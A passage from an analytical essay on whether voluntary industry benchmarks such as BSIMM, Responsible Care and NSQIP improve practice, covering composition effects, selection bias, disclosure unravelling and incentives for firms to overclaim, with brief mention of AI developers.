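It also matters who the peers are. Schultz and colleagues describe another analysis of Opower's data, in which one group of households used more electricity after receiving the reports. These households were politically conservative, used more than their neighbours, did not give to environmental organisations and did not pay for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues suggest that they saw conservation as something for people unlike themselves. A small software firm might similarly dismiss a figure that comes mostly from large banks. A comparison within its own industry, which BSIMM members can request, would be harder to dismiss.

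### From doctors and households to companies

The results apply best to practices that cost little and that one person can start. A doctor can prescribe a different drug at the next appointment, and a salon owner can change a price the same day. According to J-PAL's account of the energy reports, researchers looked at rebates for home improvements such as insulation and found that these more expensive changes accounted for little of the savings. Households had probably turned down thermostats and switched off lights. Comparisons with neighbours thus changed their habits but did little to make them invest, even though insulation also lowers bills.

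A manager who learns that most firms have an incident plan can assign someone to write one, but to hire outside testers every year, she needs a budget and the agreement of colleagues who may want to spend the money on something else. A benchmark figure can help her make the case. Still, benchmarking will probably increase the adoption of cheap practices more than that of costly ones, and some of the most valuable safety practices are costly.

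Firms that are ahead of their peers could also be more likely to slip than the energy studies suggest, because of cost. A household that uses more electricity pays a higher bill, whereas a firm that drops a practice saves money immediately and may not notice the harm for years. But a practice that already has staff and a contract is harder to drop than the habit of switching off a light. The trials on doctors and households cannot show which of these matters more.

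Companies may also have more to learn from a comparison, because a software firm can't easily find out whether its competitors review their designs for security flaws, whereas a salon could find out its competitors' prices by phone. Firms in a voluntary scheme, unlike Opower's households, have chosen to be measured, so their managers may pay more attention to the results. But the firms may equally have made the obvious improvements before joining.

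If firms responded as doctors typically do, the effect would be small. A rise of 2.7 percentage points would mean three more firms in a pool of 111 following a given practice, or an average of about three and a half more of the BSIMM's 128 activities per firm. That could still be worthwhile for a scheme that costs little.

A benchmark's operator could test this directly by giving the comparison to a random half of its members first and to the others a year later. With 111 firms and a practice that half of them follow, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, which is too large to detect an effect of 2.7 points. Comparing changes in firms' total scores would work better, but the operator might still have to combine several editions to get a clear answer.

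## Would members have improved without the benchmark?

Without a trial of this kind, a rise in a benchmark's adoption rates doesn't prove that the benchmark works, though it is the most obvious evidence. A rate can rise when no member has changed anything, and members that do change may have had other reasons. To find out what the benchmark contributed, a researcher has to estimate what members would have done without it.

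### Rates that rise when nobody changes

Suppose a scheme has 20 members and 10 of them have an incident plan. Ten more firms join, eight of which already have a plan. In the next edition, the adoption rate will rise from 50% to 60% (18 of 30 members), although no firm has written a new plan.

Departures can have the same effect. Suppose the scheme still has its original 20 members, and the operator drops five firms' out-of-date records. If none of the five had a plan, the rate rises from 10 of 20 (50%) to 10 of 15 (67%). The BSIMM drops results after 42 months, so a firm that does not pay for a new assessment eventually leaves the pool. If firms with weak programmes are less willing to pay for one, the BSIMM's adoption rates will gradually rise.

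Both are *composition effects*, changes in a group's average caused by changes in its membership. They could be large in the BSIMM. If ten firms that did not use attack intelligence had left after BSIMM15 and nobody had joined, the share using it would have risen from 63.6% to 69.4%, almost the 70% in BSIMM16. Even if none of those ten firms had open collaboration channels, their departure would have raised the share with such channels only from 31.4% to 34.2%, well short of the reported 40.5%. About seven more firms had these channels in BSIMM16 than in BSIMM15, but they may have been new members that already had them when they joined.

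Changes in membership can also hide real progress. Suppose 20 members perform an average of 40 activities, and each member adds two more. If 20 newcomers with an average of 30 join at the same time, the overall average falls from 40 to 36.

An operator can remove these effects by comparing only the firms that appear in both editions. In the example with ten newcomers, that comparison gives 10 of 20 both times, and in the example with five dropped records it gives 10 of 15 both times. But the remaining firms may not be typical, and their scores can still regress to the mean.

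Regression to the mean can make a benchmark's members seem to converge when none of them has changed. For example, ten firms might each perform 40 activities, but their scores vary a little from day to day, because an interviewee may forget something or the one person who knows about training may be on leave. Five firms have a bad day and score 36, and five have a good day and score 44. At the next assessment, both groups can expect to average 40, so the low scorers will seem to have gained four activities and the high scorers to have lost four.

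Regression to the mean mainly distorts claims about laggards, because it leaves the average of all ten firms about the same. But it can raise a whole pool's average if firms tend to join at a low point, such as just after a security breach.

King and Lenox found something similar in the chemical industry. Firms that emitted more than was normal for their size and line of business tended to improve faster over the following year, by about an eighth of the excess. They point out that a firm that has an accidental release one year and none the next will seem to have improved. Dirty firms may also have been under more pressure, or may have had cheap improvements left to make. Anyone crediting a benchmark with faster progress among its laggards first has to rule out all of these explanations.

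### The BSIMM's repeat measurements

The BSIMM's third edition came out in 2011 and covered 42 firms. *BSIMM3 Release Doubles Software Security Measurement Data and Includes Measurements Over Time* (Jacob, 2011) reports that the team had measured 11 of them twice, on average 19 months apart, and that the results showed "measurable improvement", but it does not give the size of that improvement.

The study measured the same 11 firms twice, so a change in which firms took part can't explain the improvement. But it had no comparison group outside the scheme, so we can't tell how much similar firms improved over the same 19 months. The 11 were also not a random sample. A firm whose programme is growing has more reason to pay for a second assessment than one whose programme has stalled. Firms may also do better the second time because they know what the assessors will ask for and have the evidence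 ready.

Even if membership did help, the figures may not have been the reason. Members also had a private mailing list and an annual conference where, Jacob reports, executives discussed solutions and looked for mentors further along in their careers. A firm could have learned about a practice there without looking at its adoption rate.

In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams analysed a much larger set of repeat measurements, drawn from 322 BSIMM assessments of 211 firms. Migues helped to create the BSIMM and maintains its data. Only 70 of the firms were assessed more than once, and again there was no outside comparison group.

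Weir and colleagues looked mainly at the 73 activities that a firm's central security group carries out. The average share of these that firms performed fell between 2012 and 2016, then began to rise gradually from about 2017. The researchers suggest that the share fell because the first firms to join were among the most enthusiastic about software security and later ones were less advanced. That would make the fall a composition effect, and the rise after 2017 could also be one, at least in part.

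The same problem affects the figures for single activities. The share of firms with a board to review security standards rose from 27% in 2015–16 to 52% in 2019–20. Since two thirds of the firms had only one assessment, the later figure must include many firms that weren't in the earlier one. Weir and colleagues also note that the growth in this and similar activities may reflect new outside regulations and standards, as the recording view would lead us to expect.

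Looking only at the 70 firms with repeat assessments also introduces *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain. These firms' security groups grew substantially between 2016 and 2018, but a firm must have such a group to be eligible for assessment. A firm that closed its group would not have been reassessed, so its failure would not appear in the data. By contrast, firms could return without a "satellite", a network of developers who take an interest in security, and the data include firms that abandoned theirs.

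Falling rates can mislead as well. The share of firms creating or expanding a satellite fell from 51% in 2012 to 42% in 2020, although satellites generally grew in the last years of that period. The BSIMM's explanation is that some activities become part of a firm's culture. For example, a security group does not need to recruit engineers if enough of them volunteer.

Across 190 firms, those with more security staff tended to perform more of the activities (a correlation of 0.69). Firms that hired security staff because a customer or regulator demanded it would probably have raised their scores without the BSIMM. But a manager could also have used a poor scorecard to argue for more staff, so the BSIMM may have caused some of the hiring. Separating these explanations would require comparing members with firms that faced the same customers and regulators but never received a scorecard.

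### How Responsible Care worked

The chemical industry allows such a comparison because American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary programme. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made one such programme, Responsible Care, a condition of membership. It did so after a decade in which a chemical accident at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

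The programme has ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes cover emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and *product stewardship*, which means responsibility for a product after it leaves the plant.

These codes set out what firms must do but not what results they must achieve. The pollution prevention code, for example, requires an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process, phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

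Firms implemented the codes at their own pace, and the programme did not require outside checks of their yearly self-assessments. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to remove firms that persistently failed to comply, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote.

According to Nash, at first only a consultant knew how far each member had got, and added up the results for the whole membership. In those years the programme worked much like an anonymised, questionnaire-based benchmark. In 1996 the association's board decided to give one of its committees the names of the laggards.

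Nash describes a 1995 study that asked 16 mid-sized chemical firms what Responsible Care had changed. Some said that it had led them to do little more than document their existing practices. Others used it mainly to promote their reputation, or said that it formalised what they were already doing. Two other groups said that it had helped them improve, and some of these firms called it a new way of thinking. All 16 had set up a system to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals.

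Answers like these directly address what would have happened without the programme, but managers can only guess at that and may want to speak well of a programme their firm has joined. Nash concludes that Responsible Care mostly reinforced existing norms inside plants and had more effect on how firms dealt with distributors and local communities.

### Members' emissions compared with non-members'

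King and Lenox compared members' emissions with those of other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

To make the emissions comparable, they first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of the accidental spill at which the law requires emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year. By this measure, a firm improved if its emissions fell relative to that level from one year to the next.

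After adjusting for size, initial emissions and several other characteristics, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement.

This result could still reflect a lasting difference between the two groups that the adjustments missed. King and Lenox therefore also used a *fixed-effects* model, which compares each firm with itself in other years. Its estimate of the effect of membership depends on the few firms that joined or left, because membership never changed for the others. The estimate again pointed to slower improvement by members but was no longer statistically significant. For firms as a whole, the published standard error nearly rules out a benefit. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement is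 therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed members down.

King and Lenox also looked at whether the pace of emissions reductions changed when the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly reduction was about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' was only about 2 points larger. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period. If the association had looked only at that total, it could easily have credited its programme with the improvement.

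But King and Lenox measured only toxic emissions, which are a poor guide to other parts of the programme, such as emergency planning and the treatment of distributors. Members may have made more progress in those areas. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox's models explain less than a tenth of the variation in firms' improvement, except where the models allow for fixed differences between firms.

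### Correcting for the choice to join

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argue that King and Lenox could not settle the question. Firms that find pollution hard to reduce may join in the hope of learning how, and their slow progress would make the programme look less effective than it is. The programme would look too effective if firms that would have cut pollution anyway were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrust the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plants' size in earlier years, because a plant might report a 20% drop in output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

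The working paper with this title followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. Responsible Care did not require outside certification throughout that period. In the raw figures, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year among members between 1990 and 2000 and by only 2.6% among non-members. But members' plants were dirtier and larger on average and operated in more polluting branches of the industry, so non-members are of little use as a comparison group.

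Because firms chose whether to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used *instrumental variables*, which affect whether a firm joins but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the improvements anyway, so it is more likely to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then belongs to a member for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. If such plants become cleaner than similar plants owned by non-members, the programme is probably the cause.

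The method works only if the reason for joining has no effect of its own on the Louisiana plant. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, an effect of local politics would look like an effect of Responsible Care. Another instrument was whether a firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed, but long-standing members may differ from other firms in ways that affect pollution. The study's statistical tests did not reveal a problem with the instruments, but such tests cannot prove them valid.

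Membership had no statistically significant effect on pollution on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction in pollution per employee to a 12% increase, so any benefit was probably small. In a few versions of the analysis, which estimated the effect separately for different groups of years, members' pollution was 7–9% higher than that of comparable non-members. The effect was more favourable at plants that had been dirtier the year before, so pressure or shared know-how may have helped them.

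The version they published in 2013 covers the same years but more plants (3,278, owned by 1,759 firms), and its conclusion is harsher. It finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, and its pollution intensity by 15.1%, compared with similar plants of non-members. The average plant in the sample cut its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase in pollution was equivalent to undoing about three and a half years of reductions.

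The 15.9% from the published version is the figure to cite. The 7–9% comes from only some of the working paper's analyses. Still, the change from no significant effect to a large one between two versions of the same study suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the sample and the method. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, and neither did King and Lenox.

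The cover view predicts this, at least for emissions, and it fits the improvement view badly. But because Responsible Care members commit to a code, they may gain more public credit from joining than BSIMM members do, and so may have more reason to relax after joining.

### Hospitals that compare their surgical results

The National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), run by the American College of Surgeons, is closer to a pure benchmark. According to Mayo Clinic's *Surgical metrics do not provide a clear path to improvement*, it is the most widely used system for reporting surgical outcomes in the United States. Trained staff at each hospital collect data from medical records, and the programme sends the hospital a report on its deaths, complications and lengths of stay. The figures are *risk-adjusted*, meaning they allow for how ill patients were before surgery. Unlike the BSIMM,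 NSQIP compares outcomes instead of practices.

*National Clinical Database feedback implementation for quality improvement of cancer treatment*, an article about a similar database in Japan, cites early results from 183 NSQIP hospitals, reported by Hall and colleagues. Both strong and weak performers improved, and Hall's team estimated that each hospital might have avoided 200–500 complications and 12–36 deaths. But surgery may have been getting safer everywhere, and data from participants alone cannot show how much of the improvement was due to NSQIP.

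Two 2015 studies in the medical journal *JAMA* compared participating hospitals with hospitals that did not take part. In one, Nicholas Osborne and colleagues at the University of Michigan matched each of 263 NSQIP hospitals with two similar hospitals outside NSQIP. They used data on about 1.2 million patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2003 and 2012, taken from the records of Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans.

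Their method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. Suppose deaths fall from 5.0 to 4.4 per 100 patients at member hospitals and from 5.0 to 4.5 at the others. Members improved by 0.6 and non-members by 0.5, so the estimated effect of membership is 0.1 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

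Three years after hospitals joined, 4.3% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% before. After Osborne's team adjusted for patients' health and the general trend, the risk of death was 0.96 times what it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). They found no significant effect on serious complications, repeat operations, readmissions or Medicare's costs either. Osborne told the nurses' association AORN, "Although NSQIP hospitals are improving over time, so are other non-participating hospitals" (*Hospital Report Cards Don't Appear to Improve Surgical Care*).

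The study does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. At the favourable end of the interval, the programme would prevent about one death per 200 operations. The result is evidence against the large gains the early research suggested, but the study could easily have missed a small effect like those in the audit-and-feedback trials.

David Etzioni and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic studied more than 345,000 patients treated at academic hospitals between 2009 and 2013, about half of them at NSQIP hospitals. Outcomes improved significantly both at NSQIP hospitals and at the others. According to MDedge's *Hospital participation in surgical quality program results in minimal improvements*, the two groups did not differ significantly in how their rates of complications, serious complications or death changed over time. Etzioni's team concluded that a system for reporting outcomes "does not provide a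 clear mechanism for quality improvement". A hospital may learn from a report that too many of its patients get infections without learning what to do about them.

The American College of Surgeons objected that both studies relied on claims data, the records hospitals create to get paid. It called such data inaccurate and inappropriate for measuring surgical complications. If the records miss many complications at both kinds of hospital, a real difference will be harder to detect. The objection is weaker for deaths, which are harder to overlook, and neither study found a significant effect on deaths.

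According to MDedge, the College also said that hospitals tend to work on one complication at a time, such as surgical wound infections, and that combined measures can miss the resulting improvement. For example, if wound infections make up a fifth of all complications and a hospital reduces them by a quarter, its total falls by only 5%. In Osborne's study, the confidence interval for serious complications ran from a 9% reduction to no change, so a real reduction of 5% could fail to be statistically significant.

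One research question in the protocol for a British surgical programme, *The Perioperative Quality Improvement Programme (PQIP patient study)*, is whether any benefit from taking part can be distinguished from "secular variation", meaning changes that happen over time anyway.

### When non-members learn from members

If non-members improve as fast as members, the benchmark may have had no effect, as the recording view holds. Or it may have helped both groups, in which case comparing them understates its effect. Surgeons change jobs and read the same journals, so a hospital that never joined NSQIP could soon adopt a method that a member hospital developed after a poor report.

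King and Lenox found that non-members' progress had accelerated after 1990. They considered whether Responsible Care might have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by turning the attention of campaigners and other outsiders towards firms that had not joined. But anything else that affected non-member chemical firms more than members after 1990 might also explain the acceleration.

There is better evidence that the programme influenced chemical distributors. Nash reports that they created their own code in 1991, in response to manufacturers' questions about their environmental practices. She suggests comparing distributors that carry members' products with those that carry only non-members' products. If the distributors carrying members' products had better environmental records, that would be evidence that the benefits had spread through trade. But it would not explain King and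 Lenox's result, because they compared manufacturers with other manufacturers.

Comparing BSIMM members with non-members could also miss the effect of the published figures entirely, because anyone can download the report and read the same adoption rates. Non-members lack the assessment, the private scorecard and contact with other members, so the comparison would test the effect of these services.

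A researcher could test the published figures by comparing practices instead of firms, checking whether a practice spreads faster once it is on the list than a similar practice that is not. But the BSIMM adds practices because several firms already perform them, and a practice that several firms have recently taken up may have been about to spread anyway.

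## Who takes part and who stays out

A voluntary benchmark shows how widely practices are adopted only among the firms that chose to take part. This would matter less if refusing to take part were a reliable sign of weak practices, because outsiders could then draw conclusions about the missing firms. An old argument in economics holds that refusal should be such a sign.

### Why silence should give weak firms away

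In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) each published a version of this argument. They considered sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. The best seller discloses, because otherwise buyers would take its product for an ordinary one. Buyers then think less of the sellers that remain silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on. Economists call this *unravelling*.

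Suppose an assessor has scored four firms at 90, 50, 40 and 30 out of 100. Each firm can show customers its certificate for free. Customers know the four scores but not which firm has which, so they judge any firm that hasn't shown its certificate by the average score of all such firms.

| Scores of the silent firms | What customers assume about each | Which firm gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
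| 90, 50, 40, 30 | 52.5 | The firm with 90 |
| 50, 40, 30 | 40 | The firm with 50 |
| 40, 30 | 35 | The firm with 40 |
| 30 | 30 | None |

The weakest firm never publishes its score, but customers infer it anyway. The process doesn't have to take several rounds, because firms and customers can think it through in advance.

The argument holds only if several conditions are met at once. A firm must know its score, be able to prove it at little cost, and want outsiders to think well of the firm. Outsiders must know that the firm has a score, notice that the firm has not disclosed it, and infer that the score is poor.

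### Why silence often protects them

Even a modest burden can stop the process early. If the burden of showing the certificate is equivalent to 12 points of reputation, the firm with 90 still discloses, because it gains 37.5. The firm with 50 would gain only 10, less than the burden, so it stays silent along with the two below it. Real assessments take time as well as money. Weir and colleagues report that a BSIMM assessment involves about 20 in-person interviews.

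In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that outsiders know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose there are now eight firms, two with each of the four scores, and the assessor has visited only one firm in each pair. The four unvisited firms have no certificate to show. The visited firms with 90 and 50 disclose, but the visited firms with 40 and 30 can stay silent, because customers can't tell them apart from the unvisited firms. The six silent firms have an average score of 46.7, so these two do better by staying silent than by disclosing.

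Outsiders may also be too generous when they know that a firm is withholding information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. Players tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Those who withheld information seem to have counted on this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right.

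In the four-firm example, if customers kept assuming that every silent firm scored 52.5, only the firm with 90 would have a reason to disclose. Customers of software firms are unlikely to correct this assumption through experience, because they rarely find out what a silent supplier would have scored. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

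### Secret and public lists of members

An anonymised benchmark with a secret list of members removes the pressure from customers to join. Customers can't tell which firms took part, so a firm with a low score doesn't look worse to them for staying out, and a firm with a high score doesn't look better for joining. Firms need other reasons to join, such as wanting to know how they compare with their peers.

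If the operator publishes the list of members, customers can see which firms stayed out and ask why. This puts some pressure back on weak firms to join, but not to score well. Once they join, the published average can hide their low scores. If all four firms join and customers judge each one by that average, the firm with 30 gets credit for 52.5.

The firm with 90 gets less credit than it deserves, so it has a reason to show customers its own scorecard, as the BSIMM allows. Unravelling can then start again among the members. It is more likely to succeed this time because a member can't claim that nobody has assessed it, and a customer who is refused the scorecard has some evidence that the score is low.

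An incomplete list of members shows less about who stayed out. The BSIMM left 37 of its members unnamed in 2017, so a firm missing from its list could have been one of them.

### What non-response hides

Even when outsiders can't infer anything from a firm's silence, they can work out how far a published adoption rate could be from the true one. Suppose a scheme invites nine firms, five answer, and four of those five follow a practice, so the scheme publishes an adoption rate of 80%. If none of the four silent firms follows the practice, the true rate is 4 of 9, or 44%. If all four do, it is 8 of 9, or 89%.

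If *n* of *N* firms answer and *k* of them follow the practice, the true rate lies between *k*/*N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*. The width of this range equals the share of firms that did not answer, here 44 percentage points. The published 80% is near the top of the range, and is about right only if the firms that did not answer follow the practice as often as those that did. If half of them follow it, the true rate is 67%. If firms refuse to answer mainly because they do not follow the practice, the true rate is closer to 44%.

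A larger scheme has the same problem if the same share of firms doesn't answer. If 50 of 90 firms answer and 40 of those answers are positive, the positive share among all 90 could still be anywhere from 44% to 89%. A confidence interval doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it allows for chance in the selection of firms but not for firms' reasons for refusing. In an industry with few large firms, such as advanced AI development, one or two refusals can widen the range considerably.

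Outside information can narrow the range. If two of the four silent firms describe the practice convincingly on their websites, the true rate is at least 67%.

### The BSIMM's entry requirement

The BSIMM only assesses organisations that already have a software security group, so many firms are ineligible to take part. Suppose an industry has 300 firms, and 100 of them have such a group. Of these 100, 70 have a written security policy, compared with 20 of the other 200. Even if every eligible firm took part, the scheme would report a rate of 70%, while the rate for the whole industry is 30%. A reader who knew the results for the 100 eligible firms, but nothing about the policies of the other 200, could conclude only that the industry's rate is between 23% and 90%.

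The gap is probably large for the 73 activities that Weir and colleagues assigned to the security group. A firm without such a group might do some of this work under another name, but it is unlikely to do most of it.

Members also tend to be large. The median firm in Weir and colleagues' data had 800 developers and six people in its security group, and a firm at the tenth percentile had 100 developers. At least 55 of the publicly named members were on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. The named members included 70% of the early members of SAFECode, one of the first industry initiatives on software security.

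This suggests that the adoption rates the BSIMM reports are well above those of software firms in general. The BSIMM's data can't measure the gap, because they include no scorecards for firms that don't take part.

### Which chemical firms joined Responsible Care

Responsible Care had no comparable entry requirement, and its members looked worse than other firms, at least on emissions. King and Lenox modelled the probability that each of 1,508 chemical firms was a member in 1990. Their model used the firm's size, how far it specialised in chemicals, how well known it was, how polluting its branches of the industry were, and how much its plants emitted compared with similar plants. They measured how well known each firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

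All five factors made membership more likely, but polluting more than similar firms mattered less than being large or working in a polluting industry. The published coefficients imply that a firm with average values on all five had about a 3% chance of being a member. A one-standard-deviation increase in its plants' emissions, relative to similar plants, would have raised that chance to about 5%. The same increase in either its size or how polluting its industries were would have raised it to about 9%.

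King and Lenox conclude that opportunism left Responsible Care with a disproportionate number of poor performers. But firms took part simply by belonging to the trade association, which dates back to 1872. Many of the firms that belonged in 1990 must have joined before the programme existed, perhaps because they wanted a lobbyist, so we can't judge from their emissions whether the programme attracted polluters.

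Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test, since they knew about the programme when they joined. They too were larger and dirtier than firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left in those years. King and Lenox found no sign that polluters were rushing to join or that clean firms were leaving to protect their reputations. There is fairly strong evidence that members were dirtier, but much weaker evidence that the programme attracted dirtier firms.

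### The greenhouse gas registry

A scheme that makes each firm's report public should be a good place to look for unravelling. The US Energy Department's Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program, run under a 1992 law, put companies' reported emissions cuts in a public database. Companies could hope for good publicity, better relations with regulators, and credits if the government later limited emissions. President George W. Bush promised such credits in 2002, but according to Lewis (2025), in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, the department decided in 2005 that it had no authority to award them.

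Eun-Hee Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the emissions cuts that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. They could estimate actual emissions from the fuel use that utilities must report to a federal regulator, because plants at that time had no practical way to capture the carbon.

The participants' combined emissions rose over the years even though they reported reductions, while non-participants' emissions fell. This is the reverse of what unravelling predicts, since the firms with good news did not disclose it.

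Participants could present a favourable picture without lying, because the programme let a company report on the whole firm or on single projects, and compare its emissions with a past level or a hypothetical one. Suppose a utility cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 200,000 tonnes by upgrading one plant and adds 500,000 tonnes by opening another. It could report a reduction of 200,000 tonnes, although its total emissions had risen by 300,000. Taking part but reporting only the favourable items is called *selective disclosure*.

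The difference in emissions between participants and non-participants is weaker evidence of effort than it seems. Participants tended to be large utilities under strong regulatory pressure. Non-participants were more likely to be shrinking, and a utility that generates less electricity usually emits less even if it makes no effort to cut emissions. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output).

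Kim and Lyon (2014) suggest in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* that some firms with falling emissions did not claim the credit because they feared investors would see green spending as a waste of money. They cite a study in which share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases or joined a government climate programme. AI developers could likewise have a reason to hide good safety practices if investors regard such practices as a cost that competitors avoid.

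The later paper also qualifies the earlier result. Among the 54 participating utilities it covers from 1995 to 2003, many overstated their reductions and many others understated them, but most commonly the reported and actual figures were close. A minority of companies with large gaps could therefore account for much of the difference in the total.

*Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a University of Michigan press release about an early version of the registry study, says that emissions had actually risen in 323 of 550 reports, and describes this as about 60% of participating companies. But the data cover eight years, so one company could account for several reports. The release also says that participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups, whereas the published 2011 article, which is the safer source, found that pressure from such groups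 made participation less likely.

The Energy Department's Climate Challenge was another voluntary scheme for utilities. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, reports that participants and non-participants did not differ overall in how much they cut their emissions.

Compulsory reporting removes the choice of whether to take part, but only for the organisations it covers. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) describes a study of a later federal programme that required large power plants to disclose their emissions. Emissions from those plants fell by more than 7%, but emissions rose by at least 25% at some small, exempt plants. Data from the reporting plants alone would therefore overstate the improvement.

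### Can leaders set a norm for everyone else?

Supporters of a scheme with mostly strong members can reply that it does not have to represent the industry. If it records what the best firms do, other firms can copy them. Weir and colleagues use the BSIMM this way. They identify a "starter pack" of eleven activities that tend to occur together, and at least 61% of the assessed firms carried out each one. The eleven include awareness training, a written security policy and work with an incident response team. Weir and colleagues recommend them as first steps for other organisations because the assessed firms include many early adopters of software security.

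Selective participation might even make the norm more persuasive. In the nine-firm example, a manager outside the scheme who reads that 80% of firms follow a practice will probably feel further behind than one who reads that 44% do. If managers respond to high rates as hotel guests did to the message about towels, the inflated figure could lead more of them to adopt the practice.

Weir and colleagues note that organisations prefer to adopt activities that organisations like themselves already use. A firm with 20 developers has good reason to doubt that it resembles the firms in a pool where the median is 800 developers. Six of the eleven starter activities concern governance, and the set as a whole reflects firms where a central security group sets rules for engineers. A small firm without such a group may be unable to copy these activities, or may have better uses for the money.

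The argument that outsiders will copy members also depends on the leaders joining. Responsible Care's members were dirtier than other chemical firms, and a utility that imitated the registry's participants might mainly have learned which projects to report. Evidence of such copying is thin. Non-members of Responsible Care improved faster than members, but nobody has shown that the programme caused this.

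A manager can still get useful ideas from a selective benchmark if she knows who is in it and checks whether each practice suits her firm. But a regulator assessing whether the industry needs a rule may take the 80% as proof that the practice has spread without one, when as few as four of the nine firms follow it.

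## When reported practices differ from real ones

Even the figure of four firms in nine depends on truthful answers. If one of the four that claimed to follow the practice does not, the true rate could be as low as three in nine, or 33%. How likely a firm is to give a false answer depends partly on what it stands to gain.

### When overclaiming pays

Let *B* be what a firm gains from being seen to follow a practice, for example through sales to customers who ask about it. Let *C* be the cost of following the practice, *q* the chance that someone discovers a false claim, and *F* the firm's loss if they do. A firm without the practice can start following it, for a net gain of *B* − *C*. It can *overclaim*, or falsely say that it follows the practice, for an expected net gain of *B* − *qF*. Or it can admit the gap, for a net gain of 0.

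The table shows the results when *C* is 6 and *F* is 15.

| | *B* = 10, *q* = 0.2 | *B* = 10, *q* = 0.5 | *B* = 0, *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the practice | 4 | 4 | −6 |
| Overclaim | 7 | 2.5 | −3 |
| Admit the gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firm does best by overclaiming when a false claim has a 20% chance of discovery, and by following the practice when the chance is 50%. The gain *B* is the same for a true claim and a false one, so the choice depends only on whether *qF* is larger than *C*. With these figures, following the practice is better when *q* is above 0.4.

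For a more costly practice, with *C* at 12, the firm's payoff from following it is −2 however good the checks are. The firm overclaims when *q* is 0.5 and admits the gap when *q* is above two thirds. Better checks would therefore make the published adoption rate more accurate, but they would not lead more firms to follow the practice.

The last column represents an anonymised benchmark that pools everyone's answers. Outsiders can't see what the firm said, so the firm gains nothing from a good answer. It admits the gap and does not close it. Anonymity makes honest answers more likely, but it also removes the outside pressure to improve.

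This changes if the practice benefits the firm directly. Suppose testing software for flaws saves the firm 8 in later repairs. The firm then gains 2 overall by following the practice, so it has a reason to do so even under full anonymity. If its managers had not realised how much they could save, a high adoption rate might prompt them to find out. If the saving is only 4, the firm loses 2 by following the practice in an anonymised scheme. But in a named index with *B* at 10 and *q* at 0.2, it would gain 8 by following the practice and 7 by overclaiming. Publishing names can therefore give firms a reason to follow practices that repay only part of their cost.

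Organisations usually gain at least a little from a good answer. A BSIMM member, for example, can show its scorecard to customers. But a security manager who wants a larger budget has little reason to exaggerate what her team already does, and may even prefer a bad result. Gary McGraw, who helped create the BSIMM at a company that is now part of Black Duck, said in a 2016 interview that the best business cases he had seen for security programmes used a first score to show the board that the firm was behind its peers.

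The model also assumes that a firm will lie whenever lying pays. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe a wider range of behaviour. "Saints" volunteer their failures, while "honest triers" neither volunteer failures nor distort the data. "Reactive gamers" share the aims of whoever sets the targets but manipulate the results given a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The model describes the reactive gamers. Bevan and Hood worry that honest organisations will become reactive gamers after seeing others get credit for false results.

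### Altered figures and neglected work

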